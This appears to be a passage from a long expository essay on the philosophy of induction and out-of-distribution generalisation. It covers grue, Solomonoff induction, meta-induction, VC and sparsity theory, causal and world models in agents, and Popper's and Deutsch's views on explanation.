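In Python, a program that prints zeros forever takes two short lines, while one that prints ten zeros and then ones needs a counter and a second loop. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, points out that such comparisons depend on which operations are basic in the language. This is Goodman's point about vocabulary, applied to computers. On a "gruesome" computer, the program for zeros followed by ones is shorter. If "grue" is 20 bits shorter than "green" there, the same method applied to the same emeralds gives odds of a million to one that the first emerald after the changeover is blue.

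Defenders reply that the choice of computer makes only a limited difference. Any universal computer can run another's programs using an interpreter, a program that translates between them. If the interpreter is c bits long, switching computers adds at most c bits to the shortest version of any program and at most 0.69c to the error bound. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) concludes that Solomonoff induction succeeds in the long run even for terrible choices of computer. Neth also grants that agents using different computers will, with probability 1, converge on the same predictions as their shared data grow.

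Agreement in the long run comes too late to help with extrapolation. An interpreter can easily be longer than 20 bits, which is enough to reverse the odds on the emeralds. Ebtekar and colleagues, who defend a version of the method, acknowledge that a universal prior can distribute its probabilities arbitrarily over sequences of any fixed length. Emeralds from before the changeover leave the odds unchanged on either computer, so an agent with a natural computer and an agent with a gruesome one will agree about later emeralds only after seeing some of them.

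### A method that no computer can run

Nobody can carry out Solomonoff induction exactly. Deleting the refuted programs requires knowing what each program prints, but some programs run forever without printing another symbol, and no general procedure can identify them.

No computable predictor can learn every computable pattern, as the philosopher Hilary Putnam argued in 1963. For any predictor that a computer can run, we can build a sequence of 0s and 1s by choosing, at each step, a symbol to which the predictor gives a probability of at most 1/2. A computer can produce this sequence because it can run the predictor, yet the predictor never does better than a coin toss at guessing the next symbol. *A Gentle Introduction to Quantum Computing Algorithms with Applications to Universal Prediction* therefore treats incomputability as a requirement for Solomonoff's bound rather than a flaw in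 the method.

Agents can still approximate the ideal, for example by stopping the search for short programs after a fixed time. Solomonoff described the exact method as a "gold standard" for such systems. Legg cautions in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2018) that practical approximations are less powerful and less general, and need more data. One such approximation is the Minimum Description Length principle, which prefers the hypothesis that gives the shortest description of the data.

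Neth mainly argues that the appeal to approximation undermines the reply about programming languages. Agents with different computers converge because each of their priors gives some probability to every computable sequence. By Putnam's argument, every computable prior gives zero probability to at least one such sequence, and two approximations can rule out different ones. Agents who use them may then disagree forever, even if they see the same evidence. A defender therefore cannot have both guaranteed convergence and a usable method. Neth considers the answer that an agent might adopt the exact prior as its real opinion and use approximations only for calculation. He doubts that this is possible, because a physical agent can plausibly represent and act on only a computable prior.

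Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, argues that the advice to approximate the ideal has almost no content, because every computable prediction method counts as an approximation, given a suitable choice of computer and time limit. This includes methods that predict blue emeralds as well as methods that predict green ones. Advice about which approximations do better in the short term would need another basis, and Sterkenburg suspects that it would amount to an argument for a particular inductive bias.

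### Whether the world is simple

Even if everyone agreed on a programming language, the weights would still rest on the assumption that shorter programs are more likely to be true. Goldblum and colleagues argued in 2024 that real datasets share a low-complexity structure, which would explain why a preference for simplicity works so widely. Ebtekar and colleagues object that this is an argument from past success, and that the counting result also applies to learning which biases work.

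Solomonoff's theorem does not justify preferring short programs. Sterkenburg observes that the method learns every computable pattern because every program has some positive weight, whether or not short programs have more. The method would still converge if a few long programs had a great deal of weight. Any prior over infinitely many hypotheses must favour some of them over nearly all the rest, because infinitely many weights can add up to 1 only if all but a finite number are tiny. But this requirement does not determine which hypotheses to favour.

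A more modest defence makes no claim about the world. Because nobody can show that induction will succeed, the twentieth-century philosopher Hans Reichenbach hoped to show only that it succeeds whenever success is possible. Sterkenburg finds a similar idea in the mathematics of Solomonoff induction. A weighted mixture of predictors does almost as well as any single predictor in the mixture, whatever the observations are, even if no program could generate them.

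Logarithmic loss, a standard way to score forecasts, makes "almost as well" precise. If a forecaster gives probability p to what then happens, its loss is log₂(1/p) bits, so a probability of 1/2 gives a loss of 1 bit and a probability of 1/8 gives a loss of 3 bits. A predictor's regret against another predictor is its extra loss compared with that predictor. If a predictor starts with weight w in the mixture, the mixture's total regret against it never exceeds log₂(1/w) bits, because the mixture gives any sequence at least w times the probability that the predictor gives it.

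### Following the method with the best record

The philosopher Gerhard Schurz built an answer to Hume on guarantees of this kind. His proposal, meta-induction, is to follow whichever accessible prediction methods have done best so far. The methods may include scientific ones, guesswork or even a crystal ball, because only their record counts.

Always copying the method with the best record so far can fail badly. Suppose methods A and B take turns being right, starting with B, and an agent copies A whenever their records are tied. The agent copies A on the first day, when only B is right. B now leads, so the agent copies B on the second day, when only A is right. The records are then tied again, so the pattern repeats and the agent is wrong every day, although each method is right half the time. Schurz's preferred rules avoid this by combining the methods' predictions, giving more weight to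 methods that have done better.

Under logarithmic loss, a mixture of K methods that start with equal weights has a total regret of at most log₂ K bits against the best of them. The limit is 3 bits for eight methods and 10 bits for 1,024, however many predictions the agent makes, so the average regret per prediction shrinks to zero. This guarantee does not assume that nature is uniform, which is an advantage over the circular defences of induction. The agent will come to rely on ordinary induction if it has the best record, and will switch if another method overtakes it.

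Wolpert (2021), in *The Implications of the No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Meta-induction*, accepts that such guarantees exist but denies that they solve Hume's problem. If we average over all possible outcomes, meta-induction gets the next yes-or-no prediction right half the time, just like every other method. The guarantee is compatible with this because it compares methods head to head. In principle, a method can do slightly worse than another in most possible worlds and much better in a few. It then never falls far behind, even though both methods have the same average performance. Under standard Bayesian decision theory, an agent should care about expected performance, so Wolpert concludes that a head-to-head advantage gives no reason to prefer a method. He adds that the guarantees are weak for actual science, where researchers consider few theories at a time and seldom switch between them.

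Wolpert's appeal to expected performance is not decisive, because an expectation requires a prior and he does not claim that the uniform prior is right. An agent with no prior that it trusts could reasonably want protection against falling far behind the best method in its pool. For extrapolation, however, this protection is weak. If a "green" method and a "grue" method start with equal weights, their records are identical until the changeover, so meta-induction gives their predictions equal weight for the first emerald after it. Larger starting weights for simple methods would break the tie, but they would need a separate justification.

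### Accessibility in place of simplicity

Ebtekar and colleagues combine Schurz's idea with Solomonoff's. They agree with the critics that simplicity has no absolute measure. Any prior looks like a preference for simplicity in a language designed to give short descriptions to the hypotheses it favours. They propose favouring hypotheses that are accessible from an agent's information vantage point, which is all the information the agent has or can look up.

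How accessible something is to an agent depends on how short an instruction the agent needs to obtain it. To obtain the text of *Hamlet*, an agent with no resources needs the full text. An agent with a decompression program needs only a compressed file, one with an internet connection needs only a short command, and someone who has memorized the play needs only the title. No short instruction would let anyone obtain next year's sports results today.

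The formal version gives Solomonoff's universal computer an extra tape that holds the agent's background information. Programs can read the tape, and each program's weight is still 2^(−length), so a program that retrieves a large body of knowledge with a short command keeps a high weight. The tape can also store interpreters for every programming language the agent has, which makes the original choice of computer matter much less.

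If the household assistant has only its four comfort scores and ordinary arithmetic, a preference for short formulas favours "T minus 14", which gives an absurd score of 26 at 40 °C. If it also has a physiology textbook, a short program can look up how bodies respond to heat and predict discomfort. The vantage point can therefore include local facts of the kind Norton emphasizes, while the rule for using them stays the same in every subject.

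The main theorem of Ebtekar and colleagues limits this method's regret against any other predictor, on any observations. Apart from a constant that depends only on the reference computer, the regret is at most the information about those observations that the rival's code contains and the vantage point lacks. To beat the method by 50 bits, a rival must already contain roughly 50 bits of that information. Irrelevant code does not count, so an enormous random seed does not help. A companion theorem shows that a short program cannot be expected to create much information about the data, even if it uses randomness. A rival can therefore do substantially better only by starting with relevant information that the agent lacks.

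Ebtekar and colleagues say that no realistic alternative will do much better in total than their method, but that they cannot be sure it will predict accurately. The grue program is also accessible, with a penalty of 20 bits, so the theorem allows a loss of about 20 bits at the first emerald after the changeover. An agent raised on the words "grue" and "bleen" would have a different vantage point, and the theorem would give the same guarantee for its opposite prediction. Like Goodman's entrenchment, the new account explains why "green" comes readily to us but does not show that our vocabulary matches nature. The method is also incomputable. Ebtekar and colleagues present it as an ideal for unlimited computing power and leave open how an agent should trade accuracy against computing time.

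### Evidence from neural networks

Ebtekar and colleagues think current AI systems roughly approximate their ideal, though they call the evidence preliminary. Part of that evidence concerns the bias neural networks have before training. Mingard and colleagues (2025), whose work Sterkenburg describes, set a network's adjustable numbers at random and recorded which yes-or-no function it computed. Functions whose outputs a standard compression algorithm could shorten came up far more often than others. The pattern did not depend much on how the researchers drew the random numbers.

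A theorem by Buzaglo and colleagues (2024) offers a partial explanation. In wide networks, a disproportionate share of the possible parameter settings compute functions that a much narrower network could also compute. A random search for settings that fit the data is therefore more likely to find one of these functions. But a narrow network is not the same as a short program, and Ebtekar and colleagues say it remains to be seen whether the bias extends to all short programs and how it affects practical training methods.

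Grau-Moya and colleagues (2024) trained a network to imitate the ideal directly by predicting artificial sequences, which they generated by running random programs with a time limit. The network also performed well on sequences it had not seen in training. Ebtekar and colleagues point out that, by the counting result, some of this success must come from a bias the network had before training.

Sterkenburg accepts that such findings are interesting but disputes their connection to Solomonoff. Mingard and colleagues measured simplicity with one particular family of compression methods. Their result shows that certain networks share a bias with those methods, and that the bias suits much real-world data. In Sterkenburg's view, calling this bias an approximation to a universal preference for simplicity adds no explanation, and researchers still have to find out which kinds of data it suits. He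 seems right about what the experiments establish. They support a broad and useful bias in neural networks, but they do not show that it is the bias Ebtekar and colleagues' theorem describes.

### A limited defence of Occam's razor

Sterkenburg defends a preference for another kind of simplicity in *Statistical Learning Theory and Occam's Razor* (2024). He argues that in learning theory, the set of hypotheses a learner considers should be simple, though the individual hypotheses in it can be complicated. The measure of a set's simplicity is its Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, which is the largest number of cases for which every possible assignment of yes and no matches some hypothesis in the set.

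Rules of the form "comfortable at or above a certain temperature" have a VC dimension of 1. They can label any one temperature either way, but they cannot label two so that only the lower one is comfortable. Rules of the form "comfortable between two temperatures" have a VC dimension of 2, because they can label any two temperatures in all four ways but cannot label three so that only the middle one is uncomfortable. Counting adjustable numbers would not always give the right measure, since sine curves with adjustable frequency have only one such number but an infinite VC dimension.

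A central theorem of the field guarantees that, if the VC dimension is finite, empirical risk minimization will probably come close to the best hypothesis in the set, given enough independent examples from one distribution. No method has this guarantee if the dimension is infinite. The number of examples needed grows roughly in proportion to the VC dimension.

Sterkenburg uses this to make a means-ends argument that someone who wants the guarantee should express what they know about a problem in as simple a set of hypotheses as that knowledge allows. The argument does not imply that the world is simple or that a simple hypothesis is more likely to be true. It also avoids part of the language problem, because the VC dimension depends on which cases the hypotheses can fit, not on how the hypotheses are written. Redescribing the cases can still make a difference.

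Prior knowledge limits how far a designer should simplify a set of hypotheses, because a set that is too simple may contain no good one. Rules that set only a lower temperature limit for comfort are simpler than rules that also set an upper limit, and both kinds could fit data on comfortable and uncomfortable evenings that were never hot. But the best rule with only a lower limit classifies a 40 °C day as comfortable. A designer who knows that people suffer in great heat has a reason to use rules with two limits, despite their larger VC dimension.

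## The case for relying on relevant features and causes

A preference for simple hypotheses helps an agent choose between rules, but it doesn't help the agent judge whether a new situation is similar enough for the chosen rule to work. A common view in machine learning is that extrapolation succeeds when whatever determines the outcome stays the same, however much everything else changes. A child who has seen dogs only in parks can recognize one on a boat, because an animal's location doesn't affect whether it is a dog. The agent therefore has to find out which features matter, and ideally which of them are causes.

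### What classical learning theory guarantees

*A Theory of the Learnable* (Valiant, 1984) defines learning from examples mathematically. Roughly, an algorithm can learn a class of rules if, whichever rule in the class is true, a feasible number of random examples very probably leads it to a rule that is almost always right on new examples drawn from the same distribution.

Valiant illustrates the idea with an urn that holds marbles of several types in unknown proportions. If there are ten types, then by Valiant's bound, about 2,900 random draws (2 × 100 × (10 + ln 100)) give a better than 99% chance of seeing types that together make up at least 99% of the marbles, whatever the proportions. The sample may still miss several types, but together these make up less than 1% of the urn. The bound does not help someone who then has to identify marbles from a second urn filled entirely with the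 missing types.

*Learnability and the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension* (Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues, 1989) gives a more realistic example. A man has a "medium build" if he weighs between 150 and 185 pounds and is between 5'4" and 6'0" tall. A learner that does not know these limits sees the weight, height and correct classification of each man in a random sample. On a chart of weight against height, it draws the smallest rectangle that contains all the medium-build men in the sample. This rectangle lies inside the true one, so the learner can misclassify only men who fall between the two.

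We can draw a strip just inside each side of the true rectangle so that each strip contains 1.25% of the population. If the sample includes someone from all four strips, the learned rectangle misses at most 5% of men. With 351 random men, the probability that at least one strip is empty is below 5%. Blumer and colleagues prove a similar guarantee for every set of hypotheses with a finite VC dimension, the measure of a set's flexibility that Sterkenburg uses in his defence of simplicity.

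The guarantee holds for any population, but only if the learner later faces the same population. Suppose the sample comes from a running club where nobody weighs more than 160 pounds. The learned rectangle ends at or below 160 pounds, so it works almost perfectly at the club but misclassifies every man of medium build who weighs more than 160 pounds. The club supplies the training distribution, the probabilities with which situations arise while an agent learns. The wider population supplies the test distribution, the probabilities with which situations arise when someone tests or uses what the agent has learned. Situations from a test distribution that differs from the training distribution are called out-of-distribution.

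Valiant accepted this limit. He argued that a teacher and a learner need to agree only on natural inputs, so thought experiments about "unnatural hypothetical situations may be meaningless activities". This may be a fair response to some philosophers' puzzles, but heatwaves and fevers are natural situations that one agent simply hasn't experienced.

### One red pixel

Aaronson, Lee and Li (2026), in *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, start with a case in which nobody expects a practical system to fail. A neural network learns to tell photos of cats from photos of dogs, and the top-left pixel of every training photo happens to be red. The network then receives a photo in which that pixel is yellow. It may have learned to identify the animal, or it may have learned to identify the animal when the pixel is red and give the opposite answer when the pixel is yellow. Both rules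 fit every training photo, and a neural network can represent them about equally easily. Classical learning theory gives no reason to expect one rather than the other.

Their explanation is that learners favour sparse rules. A rule is k-sparse if it depends on at most k of the n features in the data. Suppose that the true rule is k-sparse and the learner considers only k-sparse rules. Leaving out constants and a logarithmic factor, the number of training examples needed is

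(d + k log n) / ε

With that many examples, there is a high probability that every rule that fits them all has an error rate of at most ε. Here d is the VC dimension of the rules available once the k features are fixed, and the term k log n is needed because the learner doesn't know which features matter. This term grows slowly with the number of features, n. With k = 3, going from a thousand features to a million raises it only from about 21 to 41, using natural logarithms.

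The learned rule's error rate stays below ε on every test distribution that matches the training distribution on the features that the true rule or the learned rule uses. All other features can change in any way. The proof starts from the classical limit on how often the two rules disagree in training. Whether they disagree about a particular case depends only on the features that at least one of them uses, so if those features occur in the same combinations equally often at test time, the rules disagree equally often too.

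A learned rule can fail at test time even if the features in the true rule behave as they did in training. Suppose that the true answer is always the value of feature 1, which is 0 or 1, and that feature 2 is 0 throughout training. A learner might adopt the rule "give the value of feature 1, but reverse it whenever feature 2 is 1". This rule makes no mistakes in training, and no training example could reveal the error, because feature 2 never varies. If feature 2 is always 1 at test time, the rule is always wrong, although feature 1 behaves exactly as before.

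A learner limited to one feature cannot adopt this faulty rule, but one allowed two features can, and the theorem then gives no guarantee for test distributions in which feature 2 changes. Choosing the sparsest rule that fits minimizes the number of features that have to stay the same. The photo example is simpler than real photos, whose features are pixels, because telling a cat from a dog takes a great many pixels. We can treat the right rule as sparse only if we assume that the network already has something like "cat or dog" as a feature.

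The match between the training and test distributions can also be approximate. It is enough if every event that involves the relevant features and has a test probability of at least ε had at least r times that probability in training. The number of examples needed is roughly proportional to 1/r, so events that were ten times rarer in training require about ten times as much data.

Aaronson and colleagues also tried the idea on US census data. They trained models on 81,451 people in California to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, and tested them on 58,797 people in Texas. They varied a penalty on the number of features used to get models of different sparsity. The accuracies below weight high and low earners equally and are averages over five runs.

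| Features used (of 711) | Accuracy on other Californians | Accuracy on Texans |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 82.5% | 81.7% |
| 102 | 87.5% | 86.8% |
| 311 | 87.7% | 86.5% |
| 604 | 87.7% | 85.4% |
| 702 | 87.6% | 77.3% |

As the number of features increases from 102 to 702, accuracy hardly changes in California but falls by more than nine points in Texas. Someone with only Californian data would have had no warning of this drop. The less sparse models used features whose distributions differed more between the two states, as the theory predicts. Aaronson and colleagues describe this result as an association because they compared the features one at a time, while their theorem concerns combinations of features, and because they did not know which features the true rule uses.

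### Grue and the choice of features

Aaronson and colleagues apply sparsity to Goodman's riddle by having a learner predict whether a gem is green or blue from two features, the time and the type of gem (emerald or sapphire). The ordinary rule, that emeralds are green and sapphires are blue, uses only the type of gem. The "grue" rule swaps the colours after a certain date, so it needs both features. A learner that prefers sparse rules chooses the ordinary one. If that rule is true, the date is irrelevant, and it does not matter that every future date lies outside the training data.

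If the grue rule is true, the date is relevant and the theorem gives no guarantee about gems examined after the changeover. The argument therefore does not refute grue, but it does show that the ordinary inference is safe under the assumption that the true rule uses few features.

Goodman's point about vocabulary still applies. If a learner's basic feature were one that swapped emeralds and sapphires at the changeover, rather than gem type, the grue rule would be the sparser one for that learner. Aaronson and colleagues answer by making the features part of the theory. They assume that a learner always receives information about the world through distinguished features, such as separate channels for sight and sound. This is plausible for animals and for machines with sensors, but it does not establish that the true rules are sparse in those features.

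Aaronson and colleagues do remove one kind of arbitrariness. Suppose one microphone records a voice plus a hum, and another records the voice minus the hum. A rule that depends only on the voice is not 1-sparse, because it needs both recordings, but it uses only their sum. They call a rule that depends on a few weighted sums of the features a subspace junta. They prove a similar theorem for these rules, in which the relevant sums, rather than the original features, must have matching distributions.

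With this added generality, the number of examples needed can grow in proportion to n instead of its logarithm, and the theorem holds only for rules that use the sums in restricted ways. The theorem also does not solve Goodman's grue problem, because his swapped feature is not a weighted sum of gem type and date.

A learner can sometimes discover which features to ignore from changes within its own training data. *Deceptive Risk Minimization* (Majumdar, 2025) describes a simulated robot that learns a task from demonstrations in which the table's colour changes slightly from one third of the data to the next. A robot trained in the standard way fails when the table has a very different colour. Majumdar's method keeps the demonstrations in their original order and trains the robot's internal representation so that a statistical test cannot detect change over time in it. The representation becomes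 insensitive to table colour, and the robot copes with much larger colour changes. However, the method works only on features that vary during training, because the test would never detect a feature that stayed constant, such as a pixel that was red in every training photo.

### Older bounds and impossibility results

Earlier researchers looked for guarantees that did not depend on distinguished features. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, consider cases such as a spam filter that learns from some people's email and then has to work for a new user. Leaving out a term for sampling error, they prove that

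test error ≤ training error + D/2 + λ

The discrepancy D measures how much the two distributions differ in how often pairs of hypotheses in the learner's set disagree. It is twice the largest difference, over all pairs, between the rate of disagreement in training and the rate at test time. The other quantity, λ, is the lowest combined error that any single hypothesis in the set achieves on the two distributions. If λ is large, no hypothesis in the set works well for both, and training on one cannot be expected to help with the other.

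In the photo example, suppose every test photo has a yellow pixel. The ordinary rule and the reversing rule never disagree in training and always disagree at test time, so D is 2 and D/2 is 1. The bound then allows an error rate of 100%, which makes it useless. No bound of this form could do better, because it must cover every hypothesis in the set, including the reversing rule, which is wrong about every test photo. The sparsity theorem avoids the problem by giving each learned rule its own guarantee, which depends on the features that rule uses.

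The older bound has a practical advantage, though, because a learner can estimate D from test inputs without knowing the correct answers, for instance from a new user's unsorted email. The sparsity condition depends on the features of the true rule, which the learner does not know.

*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) shows that a weaker assumption, covariate shift, is not enough to ensure that a rule learned in training works on test data. Many methods rely on this assumption, which is that the correct answer for each input stays the same and only the frequencies of the inputs change. In one example, the inputs are closely spaced points on a line. The training data contain only the odd-numbered points, all with the answer 0, while the test data contain only the even-numbered points, all with the answer 1. No point changes its answer, so the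 assumption holds, and the two sets of points are spread almost identically along the line. But the obvious rule, "always 0", fits the training data perfectly and gets every test point wrong.

They prove that covariate shift combined with only a small D or only a small λ does not guarantee success for any algorithm that sees no correct answers from the test distribution. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) reports that the error can exceed one half with high probability, which is worse than tossing a coin. Like the earlier counting results, these theorems mean that success depends on some assumption about how old and new cases are related.

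### What a causal model adds

Causal knowledge can supply such an assumption. A causal model has a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its direct effects, and it gives the probability of each variable's values given its direct causes. An intervention sets a variable's value regardless of its usual causes. To predict the result, one removes the arrows into that variable, fixes its value and leaves the rest of the model unchanged.

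Suppose a display in the hallway says "warm" or "cold" and has always matched the room. Half of all evenings are warm. The person is comfortable on 90% of warm evenings and 20% of cold ones. The assistant has to predict whether the person will be comfortable if someone sets the display to "warm" by hand. If the display controls the heating, the room becomes warm and the probability of comfort is 0.9. If it is only a thermometer, the room stays as it was, and the probability is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.55.

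Each causal model predicts the result of an intervention that nobody has made. This extrapolation relies on treating the mechanisms as separate and invariant, so that changing the display does not change how temperature affects comfort. The past records fit both models equally well, so the assistant cannot tell from them whether it is looking at a control or a thermometer. Turning the dial once, or knowing how such devices work, would settle the matter.

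Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, asked whether an agent needs causal knowledge to adapt to new conditions, or whether some other inductive bias would be enough. In their setting, an agent observes some variables, makes one decision and receives a payoff. Its regret is the gap between its expected payoff and the best possible one. The agent faces changes that set or shift variables regardless of the values of other variables, and random mixtures of such changes. It is told which change has occurred.

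They prove that if an agent's regret is small under all these changes, its decisions determine an approximate causal model of every variable that influences its payoff. The model is exact if the regret is zero, and for small regret the errors in its probabilities grow in proportion to the regret. They also show the converse, that an agent with an approximately correct causal model can find decisions with low regret.

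The proof uses the points at which the agent changes its prediction. Suppose the agent wins a bet if it correctly predicts whether the person will be comfortable. We tell it that with probability q something will make the person uncomfortable whatever the temperature, and that otherwise someone will make the room warm. If the person is comfortable in a warm room with probability 0.9, an ideal agent predicts comfort as long as (1 − q) × 0.9 is greater than one half, so it switches at q = 4/9. Anyone who sees it switch there can calculate the 0.9 without asking the agent about temperature and comfort. Richens and Everitt show that enough of these switching points reveal the whole model, including relations between variables that the agent never observes.

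Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have received a certain treatment. To judge the patients' risks well without trial and error, the doctor must know how the treatment affects diseases and how diseases cause symptoms. Richens and Everitt also describe some supporting evidence from neural networks, a study by Li and colleagues (2022) of a network trained only to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. The network had developed an internal representation of the board. When the researchers altered this representation, the network's predictions changed to match the altered board, even for positions outside the training distribution.

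The theorem has demanding conditions. The agent must cope with changes to every variable in its environment, each variable must have a finite number of values, and the agent's decision must not affect the environment. Richens and Everitt expect that the last condition can be relaxed. More importantly for a learner, the theorem describes what a successful agent must have learned but does not guarantee that any agent can learn it. If the training data cannot distinguish a control from a thermometer, no algorithm using only those data can adapt to both possibilities.

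### World models in agents with many goals

A world model is an agent's internal representation of how situations follow from one another and from its actions. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that any agent that can achieve a wide enough range of goals must have one. This applies even to agents trained to go directly from observations to actions, an approach some engineers have hoped would make a world model unnecessary.

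In their setting, goals are sequences of up to n steps, such as reaching a machine, repairing it and then reporting the repair. An agent has a failure rate of δ if its chance of achieving each goal is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Let P be the true probability that a certain action in a certain state leads to a certain next state. Anyone who can watch the agent choose actions for different goals can estimate P with an error of at most

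√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

If P is 0.5 and δ is 0.1, the error is at most 0.24 for sequences of 11 steps, 0.07 for 101 steps and 0.02 for 1,001 steps. Agents that can carry out longer plans must therefore contain more accurate models.

The method gives the agent either-or goals. Suppose a robot can succeed either by having a stiff door open on at most 30 of 100 pushes or by having it open on more than 30, and must commit to one option at the start. A competent robot's choice reveals whether the door's chance of opening is below or above about 0.3, and varying the threshold narrows the estimate.

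Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the method in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, which violated the theorem's conditions, but the method still recovered the environment's probabilities with a low average error.

The theorem assumes that the environment has finitely many states, that the probabilities never change, and that the agent can see the current state, can get from any state to any other, and does not act at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act at random and see only part of their environment, and shows that less capable agents must contain a model too. But the result does not cover agents concerned only with the immediate outcome of their next action. Richens and colleagues prove that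 such an agent can be optimal without its choices revealing anything about the probabilities.

The most important assumption for extrapolation is that the probabilities never change. The theorem covers new goals in an unchanged environment, and Richens and colleagues point out that adapting to a changed environment takes more causal knowledge. The error bound is also weak for rare events. If P is 0.001, the bound for 101 steps and a δ of 0.1 is 0.0047, almost five times P. A very capable agent can therefore have learned nothing about some unusual events, which are often the ones for which it will need to extrapolate.

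### Practising in a simulated world

An agent with a world model can work out what would happen in situations it has not encountered. It starts from an imagined state, chooses an action, uses the model to predict the next state, and repeats. It can compare several plans this way and carry out the best one. It can also practise on thousands of simulated sequences and adjust its behaviour to earn more reward, the numerical signal it is trained to increase. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) separates models that predict observations, such as the next video image, from models that predict a more compact internal state.

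Dreamer 4, an agent introduced in 2025, learned a world model of the video game Minecraft from recordings of play, then practised inside this model. Although it had never practised in the real game, it sometimes obtained diamonds there, a task that takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions.

Simulation produces new situations by recombining familiar mechanisms. Suppose the household assistant has learned that an open window cools the room by 2 °C in ten minutes and that the heater warms it by 1 °C in the same time. Even if it has never used both together, its model can predict that the room will cool by about 1 °C, assuming the effects add up. If the heater has a sensor that makes it work harder in a draught, the prediction will be wrong, and more simulation won't reveal the mistake, because every simulation uses the same model. Small errors also accumulate. If each predicted step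 has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, a simulation of 100 steps has only a 37% chance of having no errors.

### When the relevant feature leaves its observed range

In the examples of red pixels, table colours and dates, an irrelevant feature changes. The 40 °C day is harder because the relevant feature, temperature, is outside the range of the assistant's records. Temperatures near 40 °C had a probability of zero in training, so r, the required overlap, is also zero and the theorem gives no guarantee. Sparsity does not help the assistant choose between the straight line and the curve either, because both rules use only temperature. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, presents a general result of this kind, which is that making the training and test inputs look alike cannot supply correct answers where the training data had no information.

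A causal diagram has the same gap. An arrow from temperature to comfort implies that heating the room to 40 °C could affect how the person feels. But to predict the effect, the assistant needs the probability of comfort at 40 °C, and its records contain no evidence about that. Richens and Everitt's theorem does not fill the gap, because it assumes the agent already responds well to every such change.

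A more detailed causal model can sometimes connect a case outside the range of past data to cases within it. Hot days are unpleasant because the body has trouble losing heat, which can also happen at 22 °C under several thick blankets. If the assistant had records of such nights and knew that heat loss linked them to a heatwave, it would have some relevant experience. But it could not learn about this link from thermometer readings and comfort scores alone, since neither measures heat loss.

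## The case for explanation over extrapolation

The household assistant's records don't contain the idea of heat loss, so someone has to think of it. The philosopher Karl Popper and the physicist David Deutsch hold that all knowledge of situations we haven't experienced starts with a guess at an explanation. People then look for mistakes in the explanation and test its consequences. On this view, nobody learns about new cases by projecting patterns in data, even when they seem to.

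### Popper's rejection of induction

In *Science*, a lecture on conjectures and refutations, Popper (1957) agrees with Hume that no observations can justify a general law. He rejects Hume's other claim, that repetition creates our expectations through habit. No two events are exactly alike, so one repeats another only from some point of view. Popper cites a report of puppies that sniffed a lighted cigarette once and turned away. A few days later, the sight of a rolled piece of white paper made them bound away, sneezing. Earlier repetitions cannot explain this, he argues, because the puppies would have had to treat those earlier events as similar too. He concludes that some expectations must come before any experience of repetition. Popper thinks animals and people are born with such expectations, which can be false. A newborn baby in this sense expects food, but its parents may abandon it.

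Popper also discusses a machine that learns laws from sequences of coloured counters. He has no doubt that someone could build one, but its designers would have to decide beforehand which counters are alike and what kinds of law the machine can find. He takes this to show that even the machine does not learn from repetition alone, and he calls induction a myth. Someone who accepts that every learner needs an inductive bias can agree with him about the machine and still call what it does induction, since it draws conclusions about unobserved counters from observed ones.

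Popper proposes trial and error in place of induction. Scientists conjecture a theory, deduce predictions from it and try to refute it. One black swan proves that not all swans are white, whereas no number of white swans can prove that they all are. Popper calls a theory "corroborated" if it has survived serious attempts at refutation. A test counts only if the prediction was risky, meaning that without the theory we would have expected something else. His model of a risky prediction is Einstein's, that stars near the sun would appear slightly out of place, which astronomers confirmed during an eclipse in 1919. He contrasts it with the psychologist Alfred Adler's theory that feelings of inferiority drive behaviour. Adler's theory could explain a man who pushes a child into the water to drown it, and also a man who dies trying to save the child, so neither case tests it.

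Popper also denies that simplicity is a sign of truth. "Every planet moves in an ellipse" cannot be more probable than "Mars moves in an ellipse", because the first statement implies the second. Theories that say more are therefore less probable, but Popper thinks science should seek them anyway because they explain more. He advises trying simple theories first because they are the easiest to test severely.

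### Explanations that are hard to vary

Deutsch (2011), in *The Reach of Explanations*, argues that testability is not enough, because anyone can invent a testable theory. For example, the ancient Greeks explained winter with a myth in which a marriage contract and a magic seed compel the goddess Persephone to visit the underworld every year. While she is away, her mother, Demeter, grieves and makes the world cold. The myth is testable because it implies that winter comes everywhere at once, and the Australian summer refutes it. But the Greeks could easily have changed the myth so that Demeter's grief drives warmth into the southern hemisphere. They could also have replaced the contract, the seed or the goddess and still predicted a winter every year.

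The seasons occur because the Earth's axis is tilted relative to its orbit, so the sun's rays fall more directly on each hemisphere for half of the year. Deutsch calls this explanation hard to vary, because all its details help to account for the seasons. For example, nobody could substitute the moon for the sun, because the moon's position in the sky does not repeat once a year. Physicists can also check parts of the explanation separately, such as the claim that a surface facing a source of heat warms more than a slanted one.

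Deutsch uses the word "reach" for an explanation's ability to solve problems beyond those that prompted it. He imagines an ancient astronomer who has never left the Mediterranean and knows of nothing south of Ethiopia or north of Shetland. This astronomer can deduce from the tilt of the Earth's axis that places far to the south have opposite seasons, that a region in between has no seasons, and that days and nights in the far north last six months. Extrapolating from Mediterranean seasons would give the wrong answer in each case.

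The astronomer could avoid these odd conclusions with the rule that the seasons follow the tilt theory in the known world and happen at the same times of year everywhere else. This rule fits every observation and has the same structure as "grue". Deutsch objects that it explains nothing. If the tilt does not cause the seasons in the far south, it does not cause them at home either, and the astronomer is left with a rule of thumb. A similar reply applies to emeralds, which are green because traces of chromium or vanadium in the crystal absorb other colours of light. Anyone who expects blue emeralds after a certain date must explain why the same crystals would then absorb light differently.

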